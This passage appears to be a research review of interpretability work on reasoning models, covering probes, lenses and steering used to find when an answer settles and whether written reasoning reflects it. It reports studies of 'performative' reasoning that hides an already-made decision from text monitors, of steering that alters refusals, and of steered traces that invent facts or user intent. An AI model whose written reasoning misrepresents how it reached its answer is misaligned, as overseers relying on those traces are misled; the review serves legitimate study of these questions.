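Another control is to shuffle the training labels, which *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) does to check that the link between labels and hidden states is real. A probe trained on shuffled labels should do no better than chance. If it does better, something in the setup is leaking the answer.

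The third control is a classifier that sees only the text. Hidden states encode the text, so a probe can succeed by picking up information that is already readable in the question. Kazei trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, and compared them with the best of four classifiers based on the question's wording, topic and expected difficulty. For Qwen3-1.7B, the hidden states added at most 3 percentage points, which is within the noise. They added 7.4 percentage points for telling refusals from invented answers. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that a probe meant to locate where a solution goes wrong scored 0.463, while a rule based only on length scored 0.469.

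A probe's advantage over a text baseline depends partly on how good the text classifier is. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) used a probe to predict from the first step of a trace whether the final answer would be wrong. The probe had an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a text classifier. But the classifier used only which words appeared, so it couldn't have detected a wrong equation. A strong language model reading the same step might close some of the gap.

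To show that a model uses information found with a probe, researchers have to change that information and compare the effect with that of a random change of the same size. Zahedi and colleagues found that information can be readable at a position where the model barely uses it. In their example, "Texas" is readable both at "Dallas" and, in the upper layers, at the last token of the prompt. When they replaced the encoded state with another at "Dallas", the model gave the new state's capital in 92% of cases, and random edits never had this effect. The same replacement at the last token worked in at most 8% of cases, so the model computes the capital mainly from the copy at "Dallas".

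A failed intervention is harder to interpret. Yuan and colleagues conclude that their error signal is "diagnostic, not causal", because neither steering nor patching made the models reason better. But when they blended in states from correct traces at half strength, one model's accuracy fell to zero. This suggests that the patch broke the model, in which case the result is weak evidence about whether the model uses the signal. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) reports a more informative failure. Pushing a Qwen model's states along a direction that tracks problem difficulty shifted the probe's reading in later layers, so the intervention had reached those layers, but it didn't change the length of the model's reasoning.

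Deleting a probe's direction from the states doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe reads either, because the states may also store it elsewhere. In a simple example from *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026), a state stores the same value y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a new one can read y from the second copy, and so can the model. In small models trained to track things like nesting depth in brackets, new probes recovered the original accuracy after such deletions. When Jiang removed one direction after another until no linear probe worked, two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy. Removing the same number of random directions reduced accuracy by less than 3%.

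Reading a model's hidden states cannot by itself show that an answer is settled. To test this directly, researchers let the model continue many times from the same point and count how often it reaches the same answer. If 19 of 20 continuations after the fourth sentence end in "B", the answer is close to settled there. Researchers also need to run 20 continuations from the question alone. If 19 of these also end in "B", the first four sentences made no difference to how often the model chose it.

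### High scores for the wrong reason

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to tell from Qwen3-14B's hidden states whether a task called for deductive, inductive or abductive reasoning (inferring the best explanation). The probe was 100% accurate, but the tasks for each type of reasoning came from a different benchmark, with its own layout and vocabulary. A probe trained to identify the benchmark also scored 100%.

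They then removed from the states everything they could predict from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response, and accuracy fell to chance. They take this as proof that the probe had detected only format, but the test can't show that, because benchmarks and reasoning types matched one-to-one, so removing one also removed the other. Their steering test is better evidence. Pushing states from one reasoning type towards another had no clearly greater effect than pushing them in random directions, and about 5 of 20 random directions did at least as well.

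It can be harder to spot when an answer probe is right for the wrong reason. Suppose a question has four candidate answers, and the model names a candidate five times in each of 200 traces. A probe tries to predict the final answer from the hidden state just before each of these 1,000 mentions. In 600 cases the next name is the final answer, and in the other 400 it is a candidate the model will reject. Assume the states encode only the next name, not the final answer. The probe identifies that name 95% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other three candidates at random.

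- Before the 600 mentions of the eventual answer, the probe is right 95% of the time, or 570 times.
- Before the 400 mentions of other candidates, it is right only if it misreads the name and happens to land on the eventual answer. The chance of that is 5% × 1/3, or 1.7%, which gives about 7 times.

In total the probe is right 577 times, an accuracy of 58% where chance is 25%. It would also pass the usual controls. Its accuracy holds on new questions and drops to chance with shuffled labels, and a text-only classifier can't match it unless the next name can be predicted from the preceding words. Yet the probe has no information about the model's decision, which shows only if someone scores the 600 and the 400 cases separately.

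### The next mention and the final answer

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) designed an experiment to address this problem in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. Just before a model writes a candidate's name, its hidden state must contain the information needed to produce that name. The researchers therefore chose positions where the next candidate to be named, M, differs from the final answer, F. At each position, they trained one probe to predict M and a separate probe of the same design to predict F.

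With K candidates, a probe that knows nothing gets F right with probability 1/K. M is never the correct answer at these positions, so a probe that has merely learned to rule out the correct candidate gets M right with probability 1/(K − 1). Han and colleagues subtract these baselines, or nulls, and call the difference between the two results the emission gap:

Δ = [ Acc(M) − E(1/(K − 1)) ] − [ Acc(F) − E(1/K) ]

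Acc is accuracy on held-out questions, and E is the average over questions, since K varies. A large positive gap means the next mention can be predicted from the states much more accurately than the final answer can.

The main test used DecisionDepth, an artificial set of logic puzzles in which every candidate plays the same role in the question, so nothing superficial marks the right one. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, solved 98.7% of them with written reasoning. Han and colleagues kept the 353 correct traces that named a wrong candidate before the right one, and probed the model's state just before the first mention of a wrong candidate. The probes identified the next mention in 96.6% of cases (null 23.4%) and the final answer in 22.1% (null 18.6%), a gap of about 70 percentage points after subtracting the nulls.

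The probe could not reliably identify the final answer until just before the model wrote it. Sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, the probe's accuracy was 18%, which is chance. Accuracy rose to 39% four tokens before the answer and 86% one token before, then fell back to 39% two tokens after.

A probe could also miss the final answer because it isn't sensitive enough. To check, Han and colleagues added a vector for the correct candidate to the states and retrained the probe. It was right 97.5% of the time with the vector at full strength, 31.7% at a tenth and 24.9% at a thirtieth. The real states gave 22.1%, so if they contained the answer in this form, the signal was very faint. The model could still have encoded the answer in another form, or it may not have computed it yet. At the end of the prompt, the probe did no better than chance, and a second model,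 Llama-3.1-8B, couldn't solve the puzzles without writing out its reasoning. If the model hadn't yet computed the answer, the low score is correct, and the experiment shows what an answer probe picks up before an answer exists.

### The opposite result on MMLU

Han and colleagues then found the reverse pattern with Qwen3-8B on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects. They fixed the rules before generating the data. Two earlier attempts with other models had failed their validity checks. In one, Llama tended to go through the options from A to D, so the next letter in its text reflected alphabetical order more than any choice.

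This time the model reasoned in its thinking mode, and the probe could combine states from the whole text so far. The test covered every position where the next option letter came within 64 tokens and differed from the final answer. Compared with always guessing each target's most common letter, the probes at layer 22 were 23.0 percentage points more accurate for the next letter and 62.8 points more accurate for the final answer. A higher layer gave nearly the same difference.

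Several further checks suggest that the probe had found the model's own answer. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one only 12%. It also led the baseline by 40 points before the trace had referred to any option letter. Copying the last letter mentioned would have given a lead of only 17.5 points. The two leads aren't directly comparable, though, because the next letter keeps changing during a trace, which makes it harder to predict than the final answer, which stays the same.

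| Model and task | Next mention, points above null | Final answer, points above null |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 73.2 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 62.3 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, logical deduction puzzles | 49.4 | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 23.0 | 62.8 |

The row for logical deduction is weaker evidence, because some of its positions come after the trace has already named the answer.

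The DecisionDepth and MMLU experiments differ in model, task, probe and choice of positions, so any of these could explain the reversal. The task may matter because models can often recall the answer to an MMLU question, while the puzzles require several steps of deduction. To narrow down the cause, Han and colleagues ran both Qwen models on both tasks with the MMLU method, but the comparison remained incomplete. On DecisionDepth, the probes for the next mention didn't train reliably with either model. This failure isn't evidence about the hidden states, since the simpler probe had already found the next mention in Qwen3.5-4B. On MMLU, Qwen3.5-4B also showed the final answer more strongly than the next mention, by 36 points at one layer. This reversal within a single model suggests that the choice of model isn't the whole explanation, but the run had failed a training check, and Han and colleagues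 treat it as exploratory.

To find out whether the decoded information affects what the model does, they also steered Qwen3.5-4B's states towards a different candidate. They first tested the method at the point where the model writes its final answer, where effective steering should change the output. It changed none of 400 answers there, so they drew no conclusion from the steering experiment.

In a last, exploratory test, Han and colleagues replaced the whole hidden state before one candidate's name with the state from before another's, within the same trace. The model then wrote the other name in 70% of cases, compared with 9% when the replacement came from a random position. This is expected, since the state before a name has to specify that name. But the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% with no intervention, which suggests that the model can name a different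 candidate partway through without changing its conclusion. The researchers hadn't decided in advance how small an effect would count as none, and they don't claim that the final answer is independent of the state they replaced.

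## Decisions that can be read before any reasoning is written

The last position of the prompt is a natural place to look for an early decision, because the hidden states there can draw on the whole question but contain nothing from the reasoning trace. If a probe there predicts the final answer, the information must come from the question and what the model computed while reading it. Probes at this position can predict several kinds of choice, but their success rate depends heavily on the task, and some detect something other than an answer.

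### Yes-or-no questions

Cox and colleagues examined five ordinary chat models: Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. Each prompt contained four worked examples and a question with two possible answers, and ended with "Let's think step by step:". The probe read the hidden state at that last colon. They built it from 500 questions per task and tested it on another 500. They randomized whether "yes" was option A or option B, so the probe couldn't succeed by predicting a letter.

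| Task | What the model judges | Probe AUC across the five models | Average change in accuracy from writing a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | Whether a sentence mixes historical periods | 0.988 to 1.000 | +1.2 points |
| Social chemistry | Whether an action is acceptable | 0.993 to 0.998 | −0.2 points |
| Sports | Whether a sentence about sport is plausible | 0.808 to 0.961 | +9.4 points |
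| Logical deduction | Whether a statement fits clues about an order | 0.688 to 0.878 | +9.7 points |

The probes are nearly perfect on the two tasks where a trace barely helps, which suggests that the models compute these answers while reading the questions. The probes are weakest on logical deduction, and Cox and colleagues conclude that the models compute those answers during the trace. But traces help almost as much on the sports questions, where most of the probes still do well. On logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gains the most from reasoning (24 points), yet its probe also has the highest AUC. All the probe scores are slightly inflated because the researchers used the test questions to pick the best layer.

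In another test, the model had to answer at once, with an ellipsis in place of its trace. For 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, this changed at most 20% of the answers. But it changed 52% of Gemma 2 9B's answers about sports, about as many as guessing would, even though the probe's AUC there was 0.956. So a probe can predict an answer that the model doesn't reliably give without its trace.

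GPT-5 also rewrote each trace to imply the opposite answer. On the anachronisms task, the rewritten traces changed more than half of every model's answers. The text therefore still affects the final answer even when the probe's predictions are almost perfect. This result doesn't show that the answers were unsettled before the reasoning was written, because the models wouldn't normally have written those traces.

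### The answer word in the question's hidden states

Zahedi and colleagues searched for answers without training a probe. They asked Gemma-3-4B 400 questions and kept the 258 it answered correctly when it wrote a trace. They counted an answer as readable if a lens ranked it first in the whole vocabulary, at any layer of any token before the trace began. For a question about the capital of the country that contains the Sydney Opera House, the Jacobian lens ranked "Canberra" first at the question mark from layer 25 of 34, well before the model wrote "Australia".

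A search over so many hidden states will sometimes find a word by chance, so the researchers ran the same search for a plausible wrong answer as a control, such as "Lisbon" where the right answer was "Madrid".

| Task type | Correct answers out of 100 | Readable with logit lens | Readable with Jacobian lens | Wrong answer readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval (one fact) | 80 | 89% | 92% | at most 5% |
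| Multi-hop (two facts) | 44 | 39% | 43% | at most 5% |
| Serial (deduction, tracking changes) | 73 | 53% | 63% | at most 5% |
| Ordering (arranging objects from clues) | 61 | 7% | 5% | 16 to 20% |

Differences between tasks could explain much of the disagreement between studies. The low rate for ordering puzzles fits the weak probe results on logical deduction, and the high rate for retrieval fits what is known about how models recall facts. But the number of steps can't be the whole explanation, because serial questions had a higher rate than multi-hop questions, which combine two facts. This is possibly because serial questions supply their facts in the prompt, while the multi-hop questions require the model to recall where a celebrity was born and then recall something about that country.

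These rates cover only correct answers. The model got 56 of the 100 multi-hop questions wrong, and including them might lower the rate. The lenses can also miss an answer that the model stores in another form. Zahedi and colleagues made no edits in this experiment, so they don't claim that the model uses the early answer.

### Whether to call a tool

A tool is an outside function, such as a weather lookup, that a model can call instead of answering directly. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, would call a tool. They used the When2Call benchmark and a second one assembled from parts of another benchmark, BFCL. Just before the first token of the reasoning trace, the probes' AUC was above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark and above 0.90 in the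 fourth.

It fell about 5% of the way into the trace, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. The dip may mean that the models reconsider, or only that the states at that point mostly encode the next few words. The prediction made before the trace matched the one at its end in more than 80% of cases and was the opposite choice in the rest.

Some of this may come from the wording of the prompts. Some When2Call prompts list no tools, which makes a call unlikely. The BFCL test combines requests that don't fit the available tools with simple requests that do. The two kinds come from different sets, so a probe that could only tell the sets apart would do well. The main results include no text-only classifier to measure the effect of wording.

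*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) did compare its probe with a text-only classifier, and found almost no early signal for a similar choice. In that study, Qwen3-8B reads a group conversation and either speaks or stays silent. Before the reasoning trace, the probe's AUC was 0.664, compared with 0.631 for the text-only classifier. After the trace, the probe's AUC was 0.976, though by then it could partly rely on what the model had written.

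When the model was fine-tuned to give its decision immediately, without writing any reasoning, the probe's AUC at the end of the prompt was 0.997, compared with 0.621 for the text alone. So a network of this size can make this choice before it writes anything, but the version that reasons doesn't seem to. Whether a decision forms early therefore depends on how the model was trained and run, as well as on the kind of decision.

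### Harmful requests and refusals

Chat software puts formatting tokens after a user's request, so the request ends before the prompt does. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the hidden states at the last token of the request and the last token of the prompt in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models. They compared harmful requests that the model refused with harmless ones that it accepted. Then they checked which of these groups the exceptions resembled at each position, the exceptions being harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

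At the last token of the request, harmful requests that the model accepted still tended to resemble other harmful requests, but at the last token of the prompt they were closer to accepted ones. Harmless requests that the model refused tended to resemble other harmless requests at the first position and were closer to refused ones at the second. Only formatting tokens lie between the two positions, and they add no information about the request, so the change must come from further computation. In a write-up on the forum LessWrong, the researchers add that the models refuse harmful requests much less often without the formatting tokens.

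Steering towards either harmfulness or refusal made the models refuse harmless requests. To distinguish the two effects, Zhao and colleagues added a question asking the models to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. For harmless requests, steering towards harmfulness changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering towards refusal generally left it at "No". But a model might also say "No" to refuse. When a reader raised this on LessWrong, the researchers replied that the refusal direction may only produce words of refusal, a shallower effect than deciding to decline.

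These chat models have to choose by the end of the prompt, because the next token starts the reply, but a reasoning model can choose later. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) gave four open reasoning models 1,946 harmful or borderline requests. For each request, they generated five reasoning traces, and then five replies from each trace. Replies to the same request varied much less when they followed the same trace. So when a model refused a request in some replies but not others, the prompt alone had not settled whether it would refuse.

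Some requests led to a refusal every time. In those cases, the model may have decided early, or its traces may always have reached the same conclusion. The logit lens doesn't help much in distinguishing these possibilities, because it mostly shows the next word. *First Token Matters* (2026) found that, at the start of the trace, words such as "Okay" rise towards the top of the ranking in the last layers and words such as "Sorry" fall, whether or not the model later refuses. If traces usually open with "Okay", the result is little evidence of whether the states also encode a refusal.

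### Answers, difficulty and first impressions

A probe can predict whether a reasoning trace will succeed even if the model has not yet worked out the answer. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks on the model's internal state at the end of a maths problem to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-7B would solve it with a trace. On test sets with equal numbers of successes and failures, these probes were right 60 to 76.4% of the time, compared with 53.5 to 69.1% for BERT, a text classifier given only the problem's words. The probes beat BERT by 1.6 to 7.3 points across datasets and models, but with 1,000 test questions the smallest differences could be noise.

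The probe more likely detected how hard a problem was for the model than an answer the model already had. Llama's probe did best on the Olympiad set, but Llama solved only 18% of those problems without writing out its reasoning. In most cases, then, the model probably didn't have the answer before it started writing.

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) supports this reading. Before the models wrote anything, linear probes predicted both how difficult people find a question and how likely the model was to answer it correctly, outperforming baselines based on word frequencies or question length. When the open model GPT-OSS reasoned with more effort, its success became harder to predict, as would be expected if more of the outcome depended on the written reasoning. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.84 for predicting success after only four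 tokens of reasoning, and attributes this predictability to the model's confidence and how easy the question is.

Cox and colleagues' probes predict whether the model will answer "yes" or "no". Hard questions can have either answer, so question difficulty is a poor explanation for the results. The probes also didn't just learn the correct answers. Qwen 2.5 1.5B got only 67% of the anachronism questions right with a reasoning trace, so a probe that always gave the correct answer would often have disagreed with the model. Cox and colleagues' probe had an AUC of 0.988, so it must have predicted most of the model's mistakes.

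The probes may still be detecting a first impression. When Cox and colleagues converted the probe directions into words, the anachronism probe's direction mapped to general terms such as "impossible". They infer that the probe detects a concept like implausibility, which is enough to predict the answer, and that the model may have no separate representation of "my answer is no". A sentence about an iPhone at Iwo Jima would activate this concept, and the model would usually answer accordingly. A text-only classifier might pick up some of the same cues, but the main results don't include one. If the model can still reason its way to a different answer, "leaning" is a more accurate word than "decision".

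### What a steering flip shows

Steering provides evidence that the probe's direction affects the answer. In every combination of model and task, Cox and colleagues changed more answers by steering along that direction than by steering along random vectors. The abstract of their conference version, *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, reports a rate of over 50%, while the longer text says only that the answer "often" flips. That rate alone is weak evidence, since random guessing would match it. The best evidence comes from the two largest models, whose answers mostly stayed the same under random vectors.

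GPT-5-mini then judged traces in which steering had produced a wrong answer. In a random sample of 200:

- 47 stated something false and drew a conclusion that followed from it, which the researchers call confabulation. In one steered trace, for example, the model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.
- 40 stated only true things but drew a conclusion that didn't follow. One trace noted that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that they were.
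- 108 had both faults.
- 5 had neither fault according to the judge, which must be a mistake, since all the answers were wrong.

Cox and colleagues argue that confabulation shows the model can still reason, since it has to choose false claims that support the new answer. They take the second group as evidence that steering can change the answer without acting through the written argument. Both points are reasonable, but more than half of the sample had both faults, and such traces became more common with stronger steering. Many of the flips may therefore involve some general damage to the model's reasoning.

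Esakkiraja and colleagues used the same method on tool calls. The table gives the share of 100 test cases in which the strongest steering changed the model's choice.

| Model and benchmark | Towards a call, with trace | Away from a call, with trace | Towards a call, no trace | Away from a call, no trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 62% | 49% | 29% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 53% | 26% | 27% | 20% |
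| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 21% | 11% | – | – |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 79% | 58% | – | – |

The paper's abstract gives the overall range as 7 to 79%. A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no choices. Steering also tended to make the traces longer, including in many cases where the model kept its original choice. In one group, the traces became 2.3 times as long.

The reasoning in the traces often supported the new choice. In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, it reasoned that the user must want the volume tool and set the volume to 100. Two other language models sorted the steered traces by behaviour. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, they agreed on how to classify 58 traces in which steering had caused a tool call. They put 53 of these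 in a category for invented facts or user intentions. In the other 5, the model acknowledged a problem and dismissed it.

When steering prevented a call, the models made things up less often. Their traces showed long hesitation or switched back and forth between the options. In one trace, the model questioned whether "Pleasanton" needed a state after it, then asked the user for more information.

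None of this shows that the model normally makes its choice at the end of the prompt. Cox and colleagues steered only the tokens after that position, including the final answer, and acknowledge that this may have pushed the model directly towards a particular answer word. Esakkiraja and colleagues steered both the prompt and everything the model wrote, so their results don't separate the effect of steering the prompt from the effect of steering the output.

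Some of the results suggest that the trace affects the decision. Qwen3-4B was easier to steer when it wrote a trace, and in two of the four comparisons steering changed more than twice as many choices as it did without one. If the trace only justified a finished decision, writing one should make little difference. A trace also gives steering more tokens to act on, but if that explains the difference, at least part of the effect still comes through the trace. In all eight groups of test cases, the model's traces before steering were longer on average where steering flipped the choice than where it didn't. The model's early leaning may have been weaker in those cases.

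A direction can also predict an answer without giving much control over it. Cox and colleagues repeated their tests on a reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B. On the anachronism task, the probe's AUC was still above 0.9, but steering hardly changed any answers. On the other three tasks, the AUC was considerably lower than in the chat models. The researchers suggest that reasoning models compute more of the answer in the trace.

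Zahedi and colleagues propose a better test as a next step. It would replace the answer only in the hidden states over the question, let the model write its reasoning without further interference, and check whether the reasoning changes or only the final answer. If the final answer usually matched the replacement, that would be much stronger evidence of an early decision.

### Which decisions form early

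The evidence that a decision can be read before any reasoning is written is strongest for recalling a single fact, where a lens found about nine in ten correct answers before the model wrote its reasoning. The evidence is also good for quick judgments of whether something is plausible or acceptable, at least in chat models, and for refusals in chat models that reply immediately. Tool calls can probably be read early too, but early predictions were wrong in up to a fifth of cases, and nobody has ruled out the influence of the prompt's wording.

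Results are mixed for questions that take several steps. Zahedi and colleagues couldn't read 57% of the multi-hop answers or 37% of the serial ones in advance, even with the better lens. An AUC of 0.9 still leaves one in ten pairs of questions in the wrong order. There is little or no evidence of an early decision for ordering puzzles, for Qwen3-8B's choice to speak or stay silent, or for borderline refusals in reasoning models.

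A question may also determine the answer before the model has computed it. Qwen3.5-4B solved nearly all of Han and colleagues' puzzles, so the question almost completely determined its final answer, even though the probe at the end of the prompt detected no sign of that answer.

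## When the answer settles during the written reasoning

After each sentence a reasoning model writes, researchers can test what answer it would give at that point. In some studies, the answer is in place by the first sentence and stays the same through hundreds of further tokens, while in others it appears only as the model writes the last step. Differences in the tasks explain most of this disagreement, and differences in measurement explain some of the rest.

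### Three readings of the same trace

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from an unfinished trace. It tested two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B. The four-option questions came from MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up version of MMLU, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

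One method was an attention probe, which reads the hidden states at all positions so far, learns how much weight to give each, and predicts from the weighted average. On MMLU-Redux, it matched R1's final answer 88% of the time, averaged over the whole trace. A linear probe, which reads a single hidden state, managed 32%, where chance is about 28%. The answer therefore seems to be readable only at some positions, which a probe has to find. An attention probe trained on shuffled labels also scored 28%, so a leak in the set-up is unlikely.

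The other two methods were forced answering and a text monitor. The monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the question and the partial trace, then named the option the model was heading for or replied "N/A". It was instructed not to solve the question itself or treat a neutral review of the options as evidence.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the trace, and the monitor caught up later. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative, because the model keeps writing as if it were undecided. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started much lower and improved more gradually. To put a number on the difference, they compared how steeply the accuracy curves rise:

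performativity = average of | slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy |

Suppose the probe is 90% accurate throughout, while the monitor's accuracy rises steadily from 10% to 90%. The monitor's curve rises by 0.8 over the trace and the probe's doesn't rise, so performativity is 0.8. If both rise together from 30% to 90%, performativity is zero.

| Model and test | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
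|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between the two tests is clear for R1 but much weaker for GPT-OSS, whose score on the hard questions is still about half its score on the easy ones. Performativity also doesn't capture a constant gap between the probe and the monitor. If the probe were always 30 points ahead, performativity would be zero, even though the hidden states would reveal the answer earlier than the text.

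Part of the gap on MMLU-Redux comes from the monitor's instructions. The monitor was not allowed to solve the question itself, and at the start of a trace there is no reasoning to read, so it had to output "N/A". A strong model that was allowed to solve the question could probably have predicted many of R1's answers from the question alone. The result therefore shows that the answer had not yet appeared in the trace, but an outside observer might still have guessed it.

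On GPQA-Diamond, R1's hidden states also contained some early information. At the start of those traces, the probe and the forced answer were both wrong about 40% of the time, whereas two independent random guesses would both be wrong 56% of the time.

### How often the answer changes

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, used only forced answering, but on four types of task. They forced an answer after every sentence of the reasoning and recorded each one. The table gives the range across four Qwen3 models with 4 to 30 billion parameters and GPT-OSS-20B at two levels of reasoning effort. The last column covers only traces in which the answer changed at least once.

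| Task | Answer never changed | Average number of changes | Share of tokens after the last change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 50–68% | 2.2–4.3 | 35–47% |
| Numeric answer | 8–31% | 6.8–13.8 | 25–51% |
| Writing a search query | 54–88% | 0.2–0.9 | 16–65% |
| Choosing one tool from a list | 87–99% | 0.0–0.8 | 24–53% |

Tool choice is almost always fixed before the first sentence of the reasoning. In these tasks the model had to pick exactly one tool and supply no arguments, which is simpler than deciding whether to call a tool at all. The paper's main result is that Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32% of queries, but that average includes tasks with very different rates. The answer almost never changed in the tool task, while it changed in about 80% of traces in the numeric task.

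Some of the difference between multiple-choice and numerical questions comes from the answer format. A model that guesses blindly among four options will match its eventual answer a quarter of the time, while a blind guess at a number will almost never match. Some of the multiple-choice traces with no changes may have started with a guess that happened to match the final answer.

An unchanged answer doesn't show that the question was easy for the model, either. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many subjects, Datta and colleagues recorded an accuracy of 5.2%, yet the answer never changed in 39% of traces. In most of those traces, the model must have started with a wrong answer and kept it. On the mathematics competition AIME 2026, where accuracy was 73%, the answer never changed in 27% of traces.

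The share of text after the last change also needs a baseline, since some text usually follows that change wherever it falls. If n changes fall at random points, the expected share of the trace after the last one is 1/(n + 1). Many of the recorded changes were brief flips that reversed within a few sentences. After Datta and colleagues filtered these out, Qwen3-4B's traces had about two changes each, counting only traces with any. Random placement would therefore leave roughly a third of the text after the last change. The actual shares were 43% for multiple-choice answers and 52% for numerical answers. Answers settled earlier than random placement would predict, but the difference is smaller than "half the reasoning comes after the decision" suggests.

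### A single decisive sentence

Scalena and colleagues tracked the model's confidence in its forced answers. They define the commitment boundary as the sentence that raises this confidence the most:

i* = the sentence i with the largest pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

where pᵢ is the probability of the model's top choice after i sentences. In GPT-OSS-20B, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Confidence was mostly either near its level without a trace or near its level after the full trace, with little in between. The answer therefore seems to arrive abruptly.

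The boundary's position depended mainly on the model. Gemma 4 26B reached it after 13 to 23% of its tokens, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43 to 68%. The tasks were logic puzzles, GPQA-Diamond and two sets of mathematics problems, all harder than most of MMLU.

Before the boundary, models often held a different answer with some confidence. Traces with these interim guesses were more than twice as long as those without (688 tokens against 306 for GPT-OSS-20B on one set of mathematics problems). Separate traces for the same problem tended to contain the same guesses. For a typical pair, 71% of all the guesses in either trace appeared in both. This suggests the interim guesses depend more on the problem than on the wording of a particular trace.

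Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning it accompanies the answer without affecting it. To test this, they changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's traces by up to five. In one condition, they ended the trace at the boundary and changed numbers before it. In the other, they kept the whole trace and changed only numbers after the boundary.

| Share of numbers changed | Answer kept, changes before the boundary | Answer kept, changes after the boundary |
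|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The text before the boundary clearly matters more, but "epiphenomenal" is too strong a word for the later text, since heavy changes to it altered 28% of the answers. The comparison is also uneven, because the model could still read its original working in full when the changes came after the boundary, but had no intact working left, and no later text in which to catch the mistake, when they came before it.

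### What happens at "wait"

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me reconsider", which a reader may take to mean that the answer is still open. Boppana and colleagues used the monitor to mark every step where the model backtracked, had a sudden insight or questioned its earlier reasoning. They then picked out the traces in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout, which were 215 of the 522 R1 traces on MMLU-Redux.

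The confident traces had 2.0 such moments per 100 steps, and the less confident ones had 4.5. GPT-OSS showed a similar ratio, with 5.3 and 9.6. These moments are thus about twice as common in less confident traces, which is weaker than the abstract's claim that they occur "almost exclusively" where the probe's reading shifts a lot. R1 sometimes writes "wait" even when the probe is certain from beginning to end.

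Written reconsiderations also have no consistent relationship in time to large shifts in the probe's reading. In R1's traces on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were about twice as common in the ten steps after a large shift. That pattern was absent on GPQA-Diamond, and in GPT-OSS reconsiderations tended to come before the shift. The results changed a great deal with the window size.

One R1 trace does show a real change of answer. The task was to give the output of a line of Python 3 code. The probe predicted option B, which would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as R1 went through the options. At step 38, R1 noted the difference between the two versions and corrected itself, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same point. By contrast, Scalena and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B often opened sentences with hedging words after its commitment boundary, when its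 answer no longer changed. A hedging word such as "Wait" is therefore weak evidence that the answer could still change.

### Stopping early as evidence

If an answer has settled, stopping the model there should not change it. Boppana and colleagues tested this by ending the trace once the probe's confidence passed a threshold and using the probe's prediction as the answer. They report saving up to 80% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond at similar accuracy. With 97% of the original accuracy retained, a 95% threshold saved 68% of tokens on MMLU-Redux, and an 80% threshold saved 50% on GPQA-Diamond.

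Datta and colleagues added a useful control, which was to stop at random points. Their probe estimated whether the current forced answer was already the final one. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

| Task | Stopping rule | Tokens saved | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Probe | 38% | 1.4 |
| Multiple choice | Random | 40% | 4.5 |
| Multiple choice | No reasoning at all | 100% | 14.6 |
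| Numeric answer | Probe | 41% | 2.6 |
| Numeric answer | Random | 47% | 21.8 |
| Numeric answer | No reasoning at all | 100% | 60.3 |

The probe does much better than random stopping, so the hidden states contain information about whether the answer will still change. But the rows without reasoning show that skipping the trace lowered scores by nearly 15 points even on multiple choice, where most answers never changed.

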